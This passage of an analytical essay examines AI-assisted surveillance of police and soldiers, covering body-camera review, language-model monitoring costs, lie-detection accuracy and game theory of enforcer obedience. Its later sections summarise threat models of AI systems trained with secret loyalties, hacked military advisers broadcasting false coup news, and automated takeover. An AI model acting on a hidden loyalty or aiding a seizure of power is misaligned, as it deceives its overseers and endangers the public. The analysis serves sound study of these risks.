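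*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a smaller trial in two Arizona towns, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Over six months, officers under Truleo's review were more likely to earn high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two towns, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. These corrections are needed because a study that measures many outcomes will probably find an apparent effect on one of them by chance.

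The fall in the use of force is the more interesting result, though it is fragile. The software itself produces the professionalism ratings, so an officer can raise his rating by learning which phrases it scores highly. He could politely explain a stop that he had no good reason to make. Officers would find it harder to lower the force figures by choosing their words, although they may under-report force.

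The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 percent among 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado, over six months of automated review. This looks much like the first result from Adams and colleagues and may come from the same trial, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

Taken with the Washington trial, these studies suggest that being recorded affects officers more when they expect a person or software to check the recording. The evidence for this is much stronger for how officers talk than for how much force they use.

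### Departments that switched it off

Aurora stopped using Truleo when its one-year, $250,000 contract ended, months before the researchers' results became public. Nothing suggests that the union was responsible, unlike in Seattle and Vallejo, California.

Seattle's police had used Truleo since 2021. In January 2023 a patrol car hit and killed a young woman, Jaahnavi Kandula. A body camera then recorded a union official, Daniel Auderer, joking about her death on the phone with the union's president, Mike Solan. KUOW, a local radio station, reported that the department cancelled the Truleo contract 15 days after the call. Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023) used public records to show that one of the two officials was involved in the cancellation.

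That looks very bad, but nothing shows that the software had flagged the call. The union also had a separate argument. Solan told GeekWire that "basically the department was spying on their employees" and that the city had breached the labour contract by never bargaining with the union over the software. The police chief later said that officers had been concerned about being spied on (FOX 13 Seattle's *There's not much I can say, but I can listen*). The department's statement, also in GeekWire, attributed the decision to reactions to press coverage. Civil liberties groups had raised concerns about the privacy of members of the public on the recordings, but Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) suggested that the union's objections might have mattered more.

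Vallejo's police chief ended the contract in 2023 under union pressure. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) quotes Truleo's explanation that these two departments, the only ones to have cancelled by then, had not met with their unions to explain the benefits. Truleo has an interest in blaming poor communication rather than its product, but its explanation also implies that the software needs the cooperation of the officers it monitors, or at least of their representatives.

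American unions can use their contracts to oppose surveillance, but the reported shutdowns of Zero Trust in China suggest that people under surveillance can get rid of a system without a contract.

### From a flag to a consequence

In each of these cases, software collected information and partly assessed it, and people completed the assessment. In Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, the police had used simple rules since 2001, such as flagging an officer who used force three or more times in 90 days. An internal affairs team then decided whether to warn the officer or notify his supervisor, according to Mother Jones' *How Science Could Help Prevent Police Shootings* (2016). Truleo likewise sends its findings to supervisors, who decide how to respond.

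Researchers have measured to a tenth of a percentage point how accurately software predicts police misconduct in Chicago, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often supervisors acted on flags from any of these systems (q). Even in a country with public records and independent researchers, it is much harder to find out whether a flag made any difference than whether it was correct.

Departments also sometimes limit follow-through on purpose. BrainMaker's flags carried no penalty. Chicago's newer Officer Support System is also separate from discipline, and the Chicago Justice Project says one of the main reasons is that the department would otherwise have to bargain with the unions. The group expects flagged officers to ignore offers of help. It is a harsh critic of the union's leadership, but Risley had described BrainMaker in almost the same terms.

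A flag can still be useful when no threat accompanies it. Stoddard and colleagues cite an experiment in which officers' use of force fell by as much as half for about six weeks after supervisors went over a recent case with them. In another, training officers to stop and reconsider what they were seeing reduced force by 22 percent. A ruler would find it harder to get the same benefit, because an officer who loses his temper may welcome help, but plotting a coup is not a mistake that training could correct.

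Police unions' objections did not always prevail. In 1998 Pittsburgh's police were about to start tracking complaints by computer under a federal order, although their union called it "spying" (Associated Press' *Computer System to Track Police Abuse* (1998)). Chicago's consent decree imposed a similar requirement after the department had put the researchers off. In both cities the pressure came from officials outside the police whose jobs did not depend on the officers under review, whereas a dictator kept in power by his soldiers has no such officials to call on.

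## What language models change in reading and judging

Truleo's software reviews body-camera recordings that supervisors would never have had time to hear. Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem on a much larger scale, because they can collect far more than their staff can read. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language, can get through nearly all of what they collect. It is much less clear whether the model can use this material to identify who is disloyal.

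### More recordings than anyone could hear

An audit of the FBI's translation programme, summarised by the website Privacy SOS, shows how large such a backlog can get. The FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it had captured. About 1.1 million of the unheard hours concerned counterintelligence, or the search for spies, which is probably the FBI work most similar to looking for disloyal officers. The FBI had fewer linguists than in 2005 and had missed its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages. According to Lengel, the FBI said the backlog in counterterrorism cases was only about a tenth of the 47,000 hours reported in the audit, but that correction would barely change the total.

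The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) describes how the linguists, besides translating, sorted through thousands of hours of phone calls to find the few that mattered. The speakers often suspected somebody was listening, so the linguists had to recognise coded words and hints.

A keyword search can reduce how much analysts have to review, but it flags a joke about a football manager because it contains the word "coup" and misses a lieutenant who says that things can't go on like this. A language model can transcribe the lieutenant's call, translate it, summarise it in two lines and compare it with what he said in earlier calls.

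According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, which relies largely on anonymous security sources, the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 already uses small language models to transcribe Palestinians' conversations, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew and search them. Commanders in the West Bank who know no Arabic can read the results without waiting for the unit's translators. The unit was also training a large model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, because existing models could process the formal language but not the dialects people speak. It was unclear whether the army had started using it. An army that wanted to read its own soldiers' conversations might have similar trouble with dialects and barracks slang.

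### What it would cost to read everything

If a ruler has a million soldiers and police officers, and each produces 10,000 words a day in messages and recorded speech, together they produce 10 billion words a day. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. English takes about 1.3 tokens per word, so 10 billion words is about 13 billion tokens. Many other languages take more. Prices differ widely between models, but at $2 per million tokens, a round figure for September 2026, reading everything once costs $26,000 a day. That is about $9.50 a year for each person watched, and even at ten times the price it would be less than $100.

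Human readers could not match this. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, which is what 12 people produce in a day. The ruler would need more than 80,000 readers, or one for every 12 people, about the same as the ratio of Stasi informants to soldiers in the East German army.

But reading everything once is the cheapest part of the job. The prices for transcription and human review in this table are guesses, meant only to show how the costs compare:

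| Task | Assumption | Cost per day | Cost per year for each person watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading each day's words once | $2 per million tokens | $26,000 | $9.50 |
| Rereading everyone's last 30 days every day | Same price | $780,000 | $285 |
| Transcribing speech | 1.11 million hours at 10 cents an hour | $111,000 | $41 |
| Human review | 1 percent of people flagged each day, half an hour each at $10 an hour | $50,000 | $18 |

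Storing the text is easy, since a day's words from all million people would fit on a laptop. Recording speech is much harder. A phone company can copy calls automatically, but the ruler needs soldiers to carry a microphone that is always on to record a conversation in the canteen.

The service could not afford to compare everyone with everyone else. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, and reading both people's words for each pair would cost $26 billion a day. The service would have to narrow the pairs first, for example by using metadata to find people who are in contact. It could then easily miss two plotters who only meet in person.

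Rereading, transcription and review bring the total to only about $350 per person per year, excluding the microphones. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues were therefore right that software makes reading cheap, but human attention is harder to scale up. Reviewing 10,000 flags a day for half an hour each would take 625 people, and their superiors would probably want them to hurry. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from different countries, including Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The army said analysts verified the targets, but according to investigative reports they spent only 20 seconds checking that each one was male. Seven people could review all 10,000 flags at that speed, but their review would be almost worthless.

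### Can a model tell who is lying?

Much of the research on judging people from their words is about lying, because researchers can ask volunteers to lie. Lying is an imperfect stand-in for disloyalty, but a disloyal officer has to lie when asked about his loyalty.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines results for 3,653 models from 25 years of research. When half the statements are lies, the software classifies 74.4 percent correctly on average (95 percent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4 percent), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without training them for the task, did slightly worse than older statistical methods. Smaller language models trained to detect lies did 3.5 percentage points better than the older methods. Psychologists who score statements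 by hand also get about 70 percent right, so Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent.

The figure could be lower for a ruler's purposes. Only 12 percent of the studies used statements that the researchers could fully verify, and 42 percent used fake reviews, which have little in common with a captain's assurances to his colonel. Accuracy fell by almost five points when researchers tested a model on a different data set, and in some studies it fell to chance on a new kind of lie. But the analysis leaves out the newest models, because the literature search ended in March 2025.

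In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four newer language models on 700 statements taken from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models judged each statement under each of seven theories of deception, with and without passages from the academic literature on that theory. Of the 39,200 verdicts, 54.6 percent were correct, about as accurate as people are. The models had no labelled examples to learn from, which may explain much of the gap between this result and the 74.4 percent. Stronger models might also do better.

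The choice of theory had little effect on the models' accuracy but a large effect on how often they labeled statements as true, which was 32 percent of the time under one theory and 88 percent under another. A ruler could therefore change an AI monitor's instructions so that it flags many more officers as traitors, without making it any better at telling loyal officers from disloyal ones.

With the 1.5 percent base rate from the Turkish example, about one in 24 flags would be correct if a detector were right 74.4 percent of the time. If it were right 54.6 percent of the time, its flags would hardly be better than picking officers at random.

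### Judging behaviour, mood and faces

A model that can see what people do as well as what they say has more evidence than one that judges single statements. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated a company for 51 days and asked ten language models to find three employees who were a danger to it. One was careless with passwords and similar secrets, one was disgruntled and one was stealing data. Of the 2,904 records the models had to search, 96.4 percent were harmless.

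Some models got a perfect score for their final verdicts, but models with equally good verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised in the initial screening. A rule that required two separate warning signs before a closer look excluded the careless employee, who left only one kind of trace. The test had three culprits in one invented company, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well a model would work in a real army.

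The simulation also illustrates a weakness of sentiment analysis, which tries to measure the mood of a text. The disgruntled employee wrote passive-aggressive messages, but the data thief's messages were deliberately neutral, to remove the most obvious emotional clue. A program that looks for anger will flag soldiers who complain about the food and can miss a plotter who takes care to sound content.

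Some systems look for clues in people's faces. Sania and colleagues report that the policing platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, used changes in facial expression and even skin pores as signs of criminality. The cameras were sophisticated, but decisions about whom to detain followed simple rules, and nothing suggests that anyone had shown these signs to be accurate. The theory that liars' faces involuntarily reveal their emotions has lost support. Markowitz and Levine cite a survey in which deception researchers had a low opinion of it.

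Nobody seems to have published a test of whether faces or brain signals can identify disloyal soldiers or police officers. A sensor might detect that a lieutenant's attention drifts during a political lecture, but loyal lieutenants also get bored, and a plotter may listen carefully. To find out whether the signal indicates disloyalty, researchers would need readings from many officers already known to be disloyal.

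### Why disloyalty is harder to learn than fraud

Banks have such examples for fraud. When a customer reports a charge for a fridge he never bought, the bank gets a confirmed case to train its model on. Fraudsters change their methods, but customers' complaints soon reveal the new ones.

A disloyal officer may never do anything that confirms his disloyalty. He may wait for a coup that never comes, or find out what he thinks only when he is ordered to shoot. Examples of disloyalty are therefore scarce, as they are in companies. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) notes that insider threats are few and evasive, and that privacy concerns can keep real data from being released. It used language models to write artificial computer logs, with 1 percent of the entries showing a threat.

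Artificial data makes research possible, but a model trained on it may learn only what the data's creators think a traitor looks like. Flynt cites a comparison in which detection methods averaged 0.99 out of 1 on the field's standard artificial data set but 0.83 on a newer one with more varied attacks.

A ruler might instead train a model on the people he has already purged. Suppose he dismissed 1,000 officers, of whom 300 were disloyal. A model that reproduced his choices perfectly would score 100 percent when tested against the list, yet 70 percent of the officers it flagged would be loyal. It would have learned whom the investigators suspected, much as Chicago's BrainMaker learned which officers the department had got rid of.

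Local officials may also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when asked for vigilance (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). A colonel who wants his regiment to look reliable has the same reason to leave out a complaint.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot solve the problem of false alarms, because real threats are so rare. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and wrongly flags thousands. This argument slightly overstates the problem, because a system that wrongly flagged only one loyal person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms, and roughly half of its flags would be right.

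Nobody could confirm such a low error rate. To be 95 percent confident of it, the ruler would have to test the system on about 300,000 people he knew to be loyal and get no false alarms. That would require another way to establish the loyalty of that many people, and having one would leave him little need for the system.

### When people know that a machine is reading

Watched people also change what they write. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more a regime represses people, the less they reveal and the less useful information it has to train its AI. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Using an experiment and censorship data from China, Yang found that an AI censor became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, and that more data did not easily fix this. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't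 what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a Crooked Timber post, credits Yang with testing the idea against data. It describes a similar argument in an earlier essay, which the post's author co-wrote, as "plausibility claims".

Yang's evidence is about censoring citizens' posts, but the mechanism should be at least as strong in an army, where a careless message can end a soldier's career. The timing is also bad for the ruler, because a crisis is when he most needs to know whom he can trust.

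Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, gives an example of such systems censoring private messages. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat said that he sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, but it disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Software can evidently find a forbidden phrase in a private chat, but this doesn't show that it can tell a joke from a plot. People also switch to other phrases once they learn which ones are dangerous.

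Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, has an interest in encouraging dissidents, but the way censors work supports his account. AI systems scan material first, and people decide ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about surveillance technology exported by China describe a similar arrangement, in which software flags suspicious users and analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

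A regime can partly make up for missing data by using text from abroad. Yang, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argues that text from democracies, where people speak more freely, is valuable for training repressive AI. Law thinks the benefit is limited because political slang on Chinese platforms often differs from that on Western ones. The same limit would apply to monitoring soldiers, since a model trained on millions of angry posts by civilians may still fail to recognize when a cautious major is sounding out a friend.

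### The case for a machine that reads everything

A language model still has advantages over a network of informants. An informant hears what the people around him say, while a model can read the messages of everyone in the army, including the informants and their handlers. A model also doesn't have to be replaced, as East German conscripts did when their service ended after 18 months, and fatigue doesn't make it miss things late in a long recording.

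A language model can also connect facts that no single person knows. Ori Goshen, the co-founder of an Israeli company that develops language models, told +972 Magazine that an officer could ask such a system whether two people had ever met, but warned that the answers often make no sense. In Flynt's simulation, the data thief copied files one day, compressed them the next and moved them out on the third. A colleague might not have noticed any of this, and someone reviewing one day at a time would have missed the pattern.

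Some of this surveillance works. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, facial recognition and movement tracking have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are otherwise sceptical, accept that AI is good at identifying known people in controlled settings and at sorting leads for human reviewers. Such identification should work in a barracks, which is a controlled setting where the army has a photograph of everyone.

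People are not good judges of honesty either. Loconte and colleagues note that even professionals often do no better than chance at spotting lies, and that human involvement tends to make an accurate detection model worse. An informant who had to decide from a written statement whether a captain was lying would probably do worse than the software.

However, an informant rarely has to do that, because the captain considers him a friend and tells him the truth. The informant's advantage is what he gets to hear, so a model cannot match it by reasoning better about the captain's messages. Even a perfect analysis of messages would not have revealed what Major Aldemir and O.K. said in the car, because O.K.'s phone was off.

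A gap in the record can be a clue, as when Turkish intelligence noticed that Gülenists had stopped phoning each other. Such gaps are more useful for finding a large network whose members all go quiet at once than for finding two men who talk on a walk. AI monitoring would probably make big conspiracies harder, since each extra member may be careless with his phone.

Staged loyalty is harder to deal with. People who know that a system scores their messages can write ones that score well, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that these displays of support may mislead a ruler about how much discontent there is. A model cannot distinguish loyal soldiers from disloyal ones if they all send the same patriotic messages, and Kyaw, the major who leaked military information in Myanmar, would probably have scored well.

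A system that reads everything will also read false accusations and faked evidence. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to the employee's account. The better models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones detected the attack but blamed him for it. An officer could exploit that kind of mistake to get rid of a rival. Informants lie about their rivals too, but a handler can question an informant and consider his motives, while nobody will investigate a faked record until they suspect it is fake.

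### Which of an informant's tasks a model can do

A language model can take over most of the desk work. It can read, transcribe and translate messages, retrieve what someone said two years ago, and check reports against one another and against travel records. Much of this was the handlers' job in the Stasi's army network, and a modern service could probably do their reading and filing with a small fraction of the staff. The service would still need people to review important cases, particularly if a flag can end a career.

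A language model can also do some of the informant's judging. If a lieutenant complains about the president's nephew in a chat group, a model can compare the complaint with a year of his messages to check whether he always talks like that. Because the comparison is with his own past, the model doesn't need examples of confirmed traitors to learn from. It can show that something about him has changed, but the reason could as easily be a divorce or gambling debts as a plot.

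A language model cannot hear a conversation at dinner unless someone brings a microphone, and it cannot be the friend a plotter decides to trust. A handler also cannot send it back to the canteen to ask what the lieutenant meant. It could question soldiers online under a false name, much as Myanmar's army tried to infiltrate the groups that helped defectors, but that would reach only people willing to discuss treason in writing with someone they may never have met.

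A model can also create distrust, as informants did, but soldiers who fear the software can put their phones in a drawer and talk more freely. They have no equivalent precaution against informants, since any friend might be one. A ruler who replaced his informants with software would make private conversation safer for plotters. If he kept a few informants and used the model to decide where to send them, he could manage with far fewer than the Stasi needed, but he would still depend on people like Major O.K. to tell him what others had said with their phones switched off.

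## Whether an AI watcher could make human enforcers punish one another

Suppose a ruler has an AI watcher, an AI system that collects and judges information about enforcers and issues findings or orders. It detects every disloyal act as it happens and never accuses a loyal officer. One day it reports that a colonel has joined a plot, and a captain receives an order to take six men and arrest him.

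A captain ordered to arrest a colonel for plotting may hesitate because he likes the colonel or fears reprisal if the plot succeeds. If he doesn't make the arrest, the AI watcher will report that too, and a major will receive an order to arrest the captain. The major then has the same choice. In the deterrence condition, p × q × L > g, detection (p) is now 1, but follow-through (q) still depends on whether someone carries out the arrest.

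The enforcer regress could stop in at least three ways. The monitor at the top could be impossible to bribe, the watchers could monitor one another in a circle, or officers could all expect one another to obey.

### A monitor nobody can buy

Hurwicz's chain of guardians ends if the last one is honest, and an AI looks like a good candidate to be that guardian. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over their roles, argues that AI systems would appeal to a state because, if the state can control them, they do not take bribes, build their own following or challenge authority out of personal conviction. By contrast, Nazim Kzar, a human monitor at the top as Iraq's security chief, attempted a coup.

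If an AI monitor is honest, nobody has to watch it in turn, but its findings deter officers only if other officers act on them. Even an incorruptible judge depends on bailiffs to detain the people he convicts.

### Watchers in a circle

A ruler could also have the services watch one another in a circle, with none above the rest. The military police would watch the secret police, the secret police would watch the presidential guard, and the guard would watch the military police. Each service would do its job because another would punish it for failing to. The Iraqi and Syrian services that spied on one another came fairly close to this arrangement.

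Punishing people leaves the punisher worse off. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes simulations by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which players could break a norm and others could punish them at a loss to themselves. Punishment gradually faded because nobody had a direct reason to accept that loss. When players could also punish those who had let an offender off, they had a strong reason to punish offenders, and the norm became more established.

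*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) finds a similar weakness in a model of people who defend democracy. The model assumes that defenders, who punish disruptors, beat them head to head. But a population of only defenders is unstable, because people who never punish do better than defenders when there are no disruptors. In one version, disruptors then displace the people who never punish, defenders displace the disruptors, and the cycle repeats.

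This is only an analogy, but something similar could happen in an army barracks during ten quiet years. An officer who strictly reported his colleagues would make enemies, while a more easy-going one would be popular and get promoted. By the time a plot came, few officers would be used to arresting anyone.

An AI watcher would help a circle of enforcers at its weakest point, which is noticing when someone fails to punish. A military policeman can claim that he found no evidence, but not if the AI watcher sent him the evidence and recorded that he opened it. The three services might still agree to leave one another alone. The AI watcher would detect the agreement and report it to them, but whether any service acts on the report depends on what it expects the other two to do.

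### Expecting others to obey

In his lecture *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Basu (2018) asks why a new law changes what anyone does, when it is only ink on paper. Economists usually answer that the law adds a fine and some chance of having to pay it. But the person who has to impose the fine has interests of his own. Kelley (2018), in *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'*, reports Basu's view that lawmakers should treat the enforcer as "a human being with human follies". In Basu's account, a law works as a focal point, or a signpost that helps people coordinate. He writes that the might of a republic lies in "nothing more than the beliefs and expectations of ordinary people".

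His lecture uses a simple game to show that expectations alone can keep people punctual or late. Two people have a meeting at 8 a.m., and each gains 10 if it starts on time. The effort of being punctual takes away 3, and someone who doesn't bother arrives on time only half the time. If both are punctual, each ends up with 7, and either would drop to 5 by not bothering. If neither bothers, each gets 2.5 on average, and either would drop to 2 by being punctual alone. An office can therefore stay punctual or stay late with the same people and the same rewards.

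Officers ordered to arrest a colleague face a harsher version of this game. Suppose carrying out the arrest does an officer 20 units of harm through danger, guilt and lost friends. Refusing does him 100x units of harm, where x is the share of his colleagues who would punish him for it. He obeys if refusing would harm him more, which is when x is above 0.2.

If all officers expect one another to obey, x is 1, the expected penalty for refusing is 100, and they all obey. If they all expect one another to refuse, x is 0, the expected penalty is zero, and nobody obeys. Both situations can last with the same officers, ruler and official penalties. Small differences in expectations near the threshold can also grow. If officers think 25 percent of their colleagues would punish them, they obey and expect more obedience next time. If they think 15 percent would, they refuse and expect less.

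The cost of refusing is 100x only if somebody is sure to notice the refusal. With a lower chance of detection, officers need to expect more of their colleagues to punish them before they obey:

| Chance that anyone notices a refusal | Share of colleagues who must be willing to punish |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 100% | 20% |

Surveillance can matter a great deal, but only if x is high enough. If x is 0.3, officers refuse when half of all refusals go unnoticed and obey when every refusal is detected, so an AI watcher would be worth the money to a ruler in that position. If x is 0.1, even perfect detection does not make officers obey, because too few people respond to the refusals it records. Detection can lower the value of x needed for obedience to 0.2 but no further, and it does not determine x.

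The threshold also depends on the order. If an officer loses 60 by firing on a crowd, he obeys only if x is above 0.6, so the same men might arrest a colonel but refuse to shoot demonstrators. A minority who always obey can partly offset this. If 25 percent of officers have committed too many crimes to survive a change of regime, as members of the Iraqi security services had, x cannot fall below 0.25. Everyone else will then carry out an order that means a loss of 20, though not necessarily one that means a loss of 60.

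These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the officers who would obey are also the ones who would punish refusers. This seems reasonable because an order to punish a refuser is itself unpleasant. However, an officer might be willing to arrest a stranger but not a friend.

#### When an enforcer sees too much

Basu describes another game in the lecture, in which two people can cooperate or cheat and a third player, evidently the enforcer, can impose a fine. The payoffs make two outcomes stable. In one, both people cheat and the enforcer leaves them alone. In the other, both cooperate and the enforcer is ready to fine them.

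The cooperative outcome depends on the enforcer committing himself to the fine before he knows what the others have done. Once somebody has cheated, he gets 2 by doing nothing and only 1 by applying the fine. An enforcer with perfect information would see the cheating first and prefer to ignore it, and the others would cheat because they can work this out, so better detection makes the outcome of this game worse. The payoffs are only a lecturer's illustration, but a policeman who finds out that his friend is plotting may well wish he didn't know. He needs another reason to act, which in the obedience example is fear of his colleagues.

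#### A million rebels and a hundred cells

Shared expectations can keep a ruler in power even if nobody wants him. Basu (1986), drawing on the Czech dissident Václav Havel, describes a popular model of power in which everybody would be happier if the ruler fell, but no individual will withhold cooperation alone. This model is an Assurance Game, in which each person would refuse to cooperate if assured that the others would too.

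A later puzzle suggests that a ruler might need very few willing enforcers. Basu (2021), in *An existential threat to humanity*, imagines a million citizens who want to rebel against a leader who can catch and jail at most 100 of them. He calls this the Incarceration Game. If they all rebel, each has a one in 10,000 chance of going to jail, which hardly anyone would fear. But if the leader announces the order in which he will jail people, the first 100 on his list know that they would certainly go to jail, so they stay at home. The next 100 can work this out and realise that they would be jailed instead, so they stay at home too. The same reasoning applies all the way down the list, so nobody rebels and nobody is jailed.

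This is a better argument for an AI watcher than the low cost of reading messages. The announcement works only if the leader can tell which of a million people have rebelled, and with perfect detection he could. He would then need only enough reliable men to make 100 arrests, far fewer than a fifth of an army.

The reasoning is fragile, though, because it has 10,000 steps and everyone has to trust everyone else to follow it. If the first 300 people on the list are angry enough to rebel anyway, the cells are full and the other 999,700 are safe. Soldiers are also harder to jail than citizens, especially a general surrounded by his division, and the jailers must be on the list too.

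In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu (2021) treats the game as a warning about leaders. He wants people to design conventions in advance that limit a leader's power.

### What officers hear about one another

Officers cannot observe x, so they have to guess it from what they hear and see. A ruler who controls what they hear might therefore be able to raise x without making any officer more loyal.

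Coups provide the best evidence on this. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer acts on what he expects the others to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers do this because they can hardly tell on the spot whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

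That is why broadcasting stations matter so much in a coup. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh's original contribution concerns the content of the broadcast. Broadcasting that the coup has already won, with wide support, can make this true even if it was false at first. *Power Lies Trembling*, a forum review of his book and two others, reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

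It matters whether officers hear such news separately or together. If 100 officers each learn privately that the president has fled, each may think the other 99 don't know and will keep obeying. If they all hear it on parade, each knows the others have heard it too, and obedience can collapse within minutes. Game theorists call such information common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on it.

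AI could give a ruler much finer control over what soldiers hear than a broadcasting station does. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a hypothetical army in which most personnel ask the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A ruler who controlled such a system could have it tell everyone that the coup had failed. He could also hide refusals. If 30 of 100 garrisons refuse an order, and each is told that the other 99 obeyed, each of the 30 will think it is alone.

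Announcing to officers that their colleagues are loyal would probably work better in quiet times than in a crisis, when the ruler needs it. In quiet times officers have little reason to doubt that their colleagues obey, and the messages match what they see. In a crisis they know that the ruler would announce complete loyalty whether or not it was true, so they learn nothing from the announcement. Cutting communications doesn't solve this, because officers would take a dead phone as a sign that something is wrong, and the ruler needs working phones to command his army.

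Officers also learn a lot without any equipment, such as by looking at one another in a truck. *Power Lies Trembling* mentions that coups can happen through the way someone handles a meeting of powerful people, such as all the generals in an army. A ruler who controls every network still doesn't control who speaks first in that meeting.

Public events are the hardest for a ruler to manage, because everyone sees them and knows that everyone else does too. In Leipzig in 1989, the police, the militiamen and their commanders could all see 70,000 people on the ring road. During the Wagner mutiny, each unit that stood aside gave the next one a reason to do the same. But a public event can also help a ruler. When Erdoğan appeared on television by video call in 2016, viewers could see that the plotters had not caught him. Convincing fake video may since have weakened that kind of proof for both rulers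 and plotters, and officers who distrust their screens will rely more on what they see in person.

### The people behind a ruler's machine

For a human ruler, an AI watcher also moves part of the regress to the people who build, run or can alter the system. An operator who removes his cousin's name from the findings reduces p to zero for the cousin, and a report of the removal has no effect if the operator can remove that too.

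A more worrying possibility is that the system secretly works for someone else. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and compares such a system to a human spy. In its main scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with AI systems that obey him and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, until systems that have it are running inside the government and the army. Nobody in either institution has to be a traitor for this to happen, because the loyalty was built in years earlier at the company.

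In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed. The deception that developers could train into a system was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. Davidson and his colleagues expected secret loyalties to become easier to insert as AI systems take over AI development and fewer people see what happens. Detection methods may also improve, so it is unclear whether secret loyalties will become easier or harder to detect.

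Their remedies include auditing military AI for hidden aims and applying counterbalancing to software by buying from several independent suppliers, so that no single one can subvert all of it. They propose this to protect democracies, but a dictator who worried about his programmers could borrow the idea. The auditors and rival suppliers would then be more well-informed people for him to worry about, as the extra armies and agencies were for Quinlivan's rulers. He probably couldn't check an audit himself. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that if all the suppliers used AI from the same project to design their systems, one hidden loyalty could still reach every system.

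### Replacing the enforcers

So far the soldiers and police have stayed human. *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* are both more concerned about what happens when they don't.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which security forces tie a government to the people it rules. If a government antagonises its forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they could overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. Automation weakens both ties, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance both more pervasive and more accurate.

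Forethought makes a similar argument about democracies. Mature democracies rarely have coup attempts, according to the report, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation plays the same role as x in the obedience example, but here it protects a constitution instead of a ruler. If machines that obey one man replace the soldiers, he no longer has to care what soldiers expect of one another. He could later replace even the allies who helped him gain power.

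Both arguments are mostly about replacing human soldiers with robots. They give a ruler good reason to do so, but they don't show that watching human soldiers more closely would make them arrest their friends. If anything, they support the opposite view, since both assume that soldiers' ability to refuse orders remains a check for as long as the soldiers are human.

### Would AI make a dictator less secure?

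The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because they depend on threats, which don't work on an AI agent. The police can't jail it, and it can relocate or multiply. It can also only simulate loyalty to the nation or the party. Veitch adds that a state which uses AI to reduce the need for human labour will have more redundant and disaffected citizens to deal with.

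In the deterrence condition, L is zero for a machine. A ruler who replaces a captain with a program therefore cannot use fear to control it, as he did with the captain.

This is a good argument against trusting an autonomous agent, but it rests on legal theory, and Veitch doesn't test it against any case. Punishment is also not the only form of control. People can't punish a lock, but they rely on locks because they can test them and replace the bad ones. Much of what Veitch writes about agents relocating and multiplying applies to those that act on their own across networks, and much less to a program on a government server that reads messages and produces a list.

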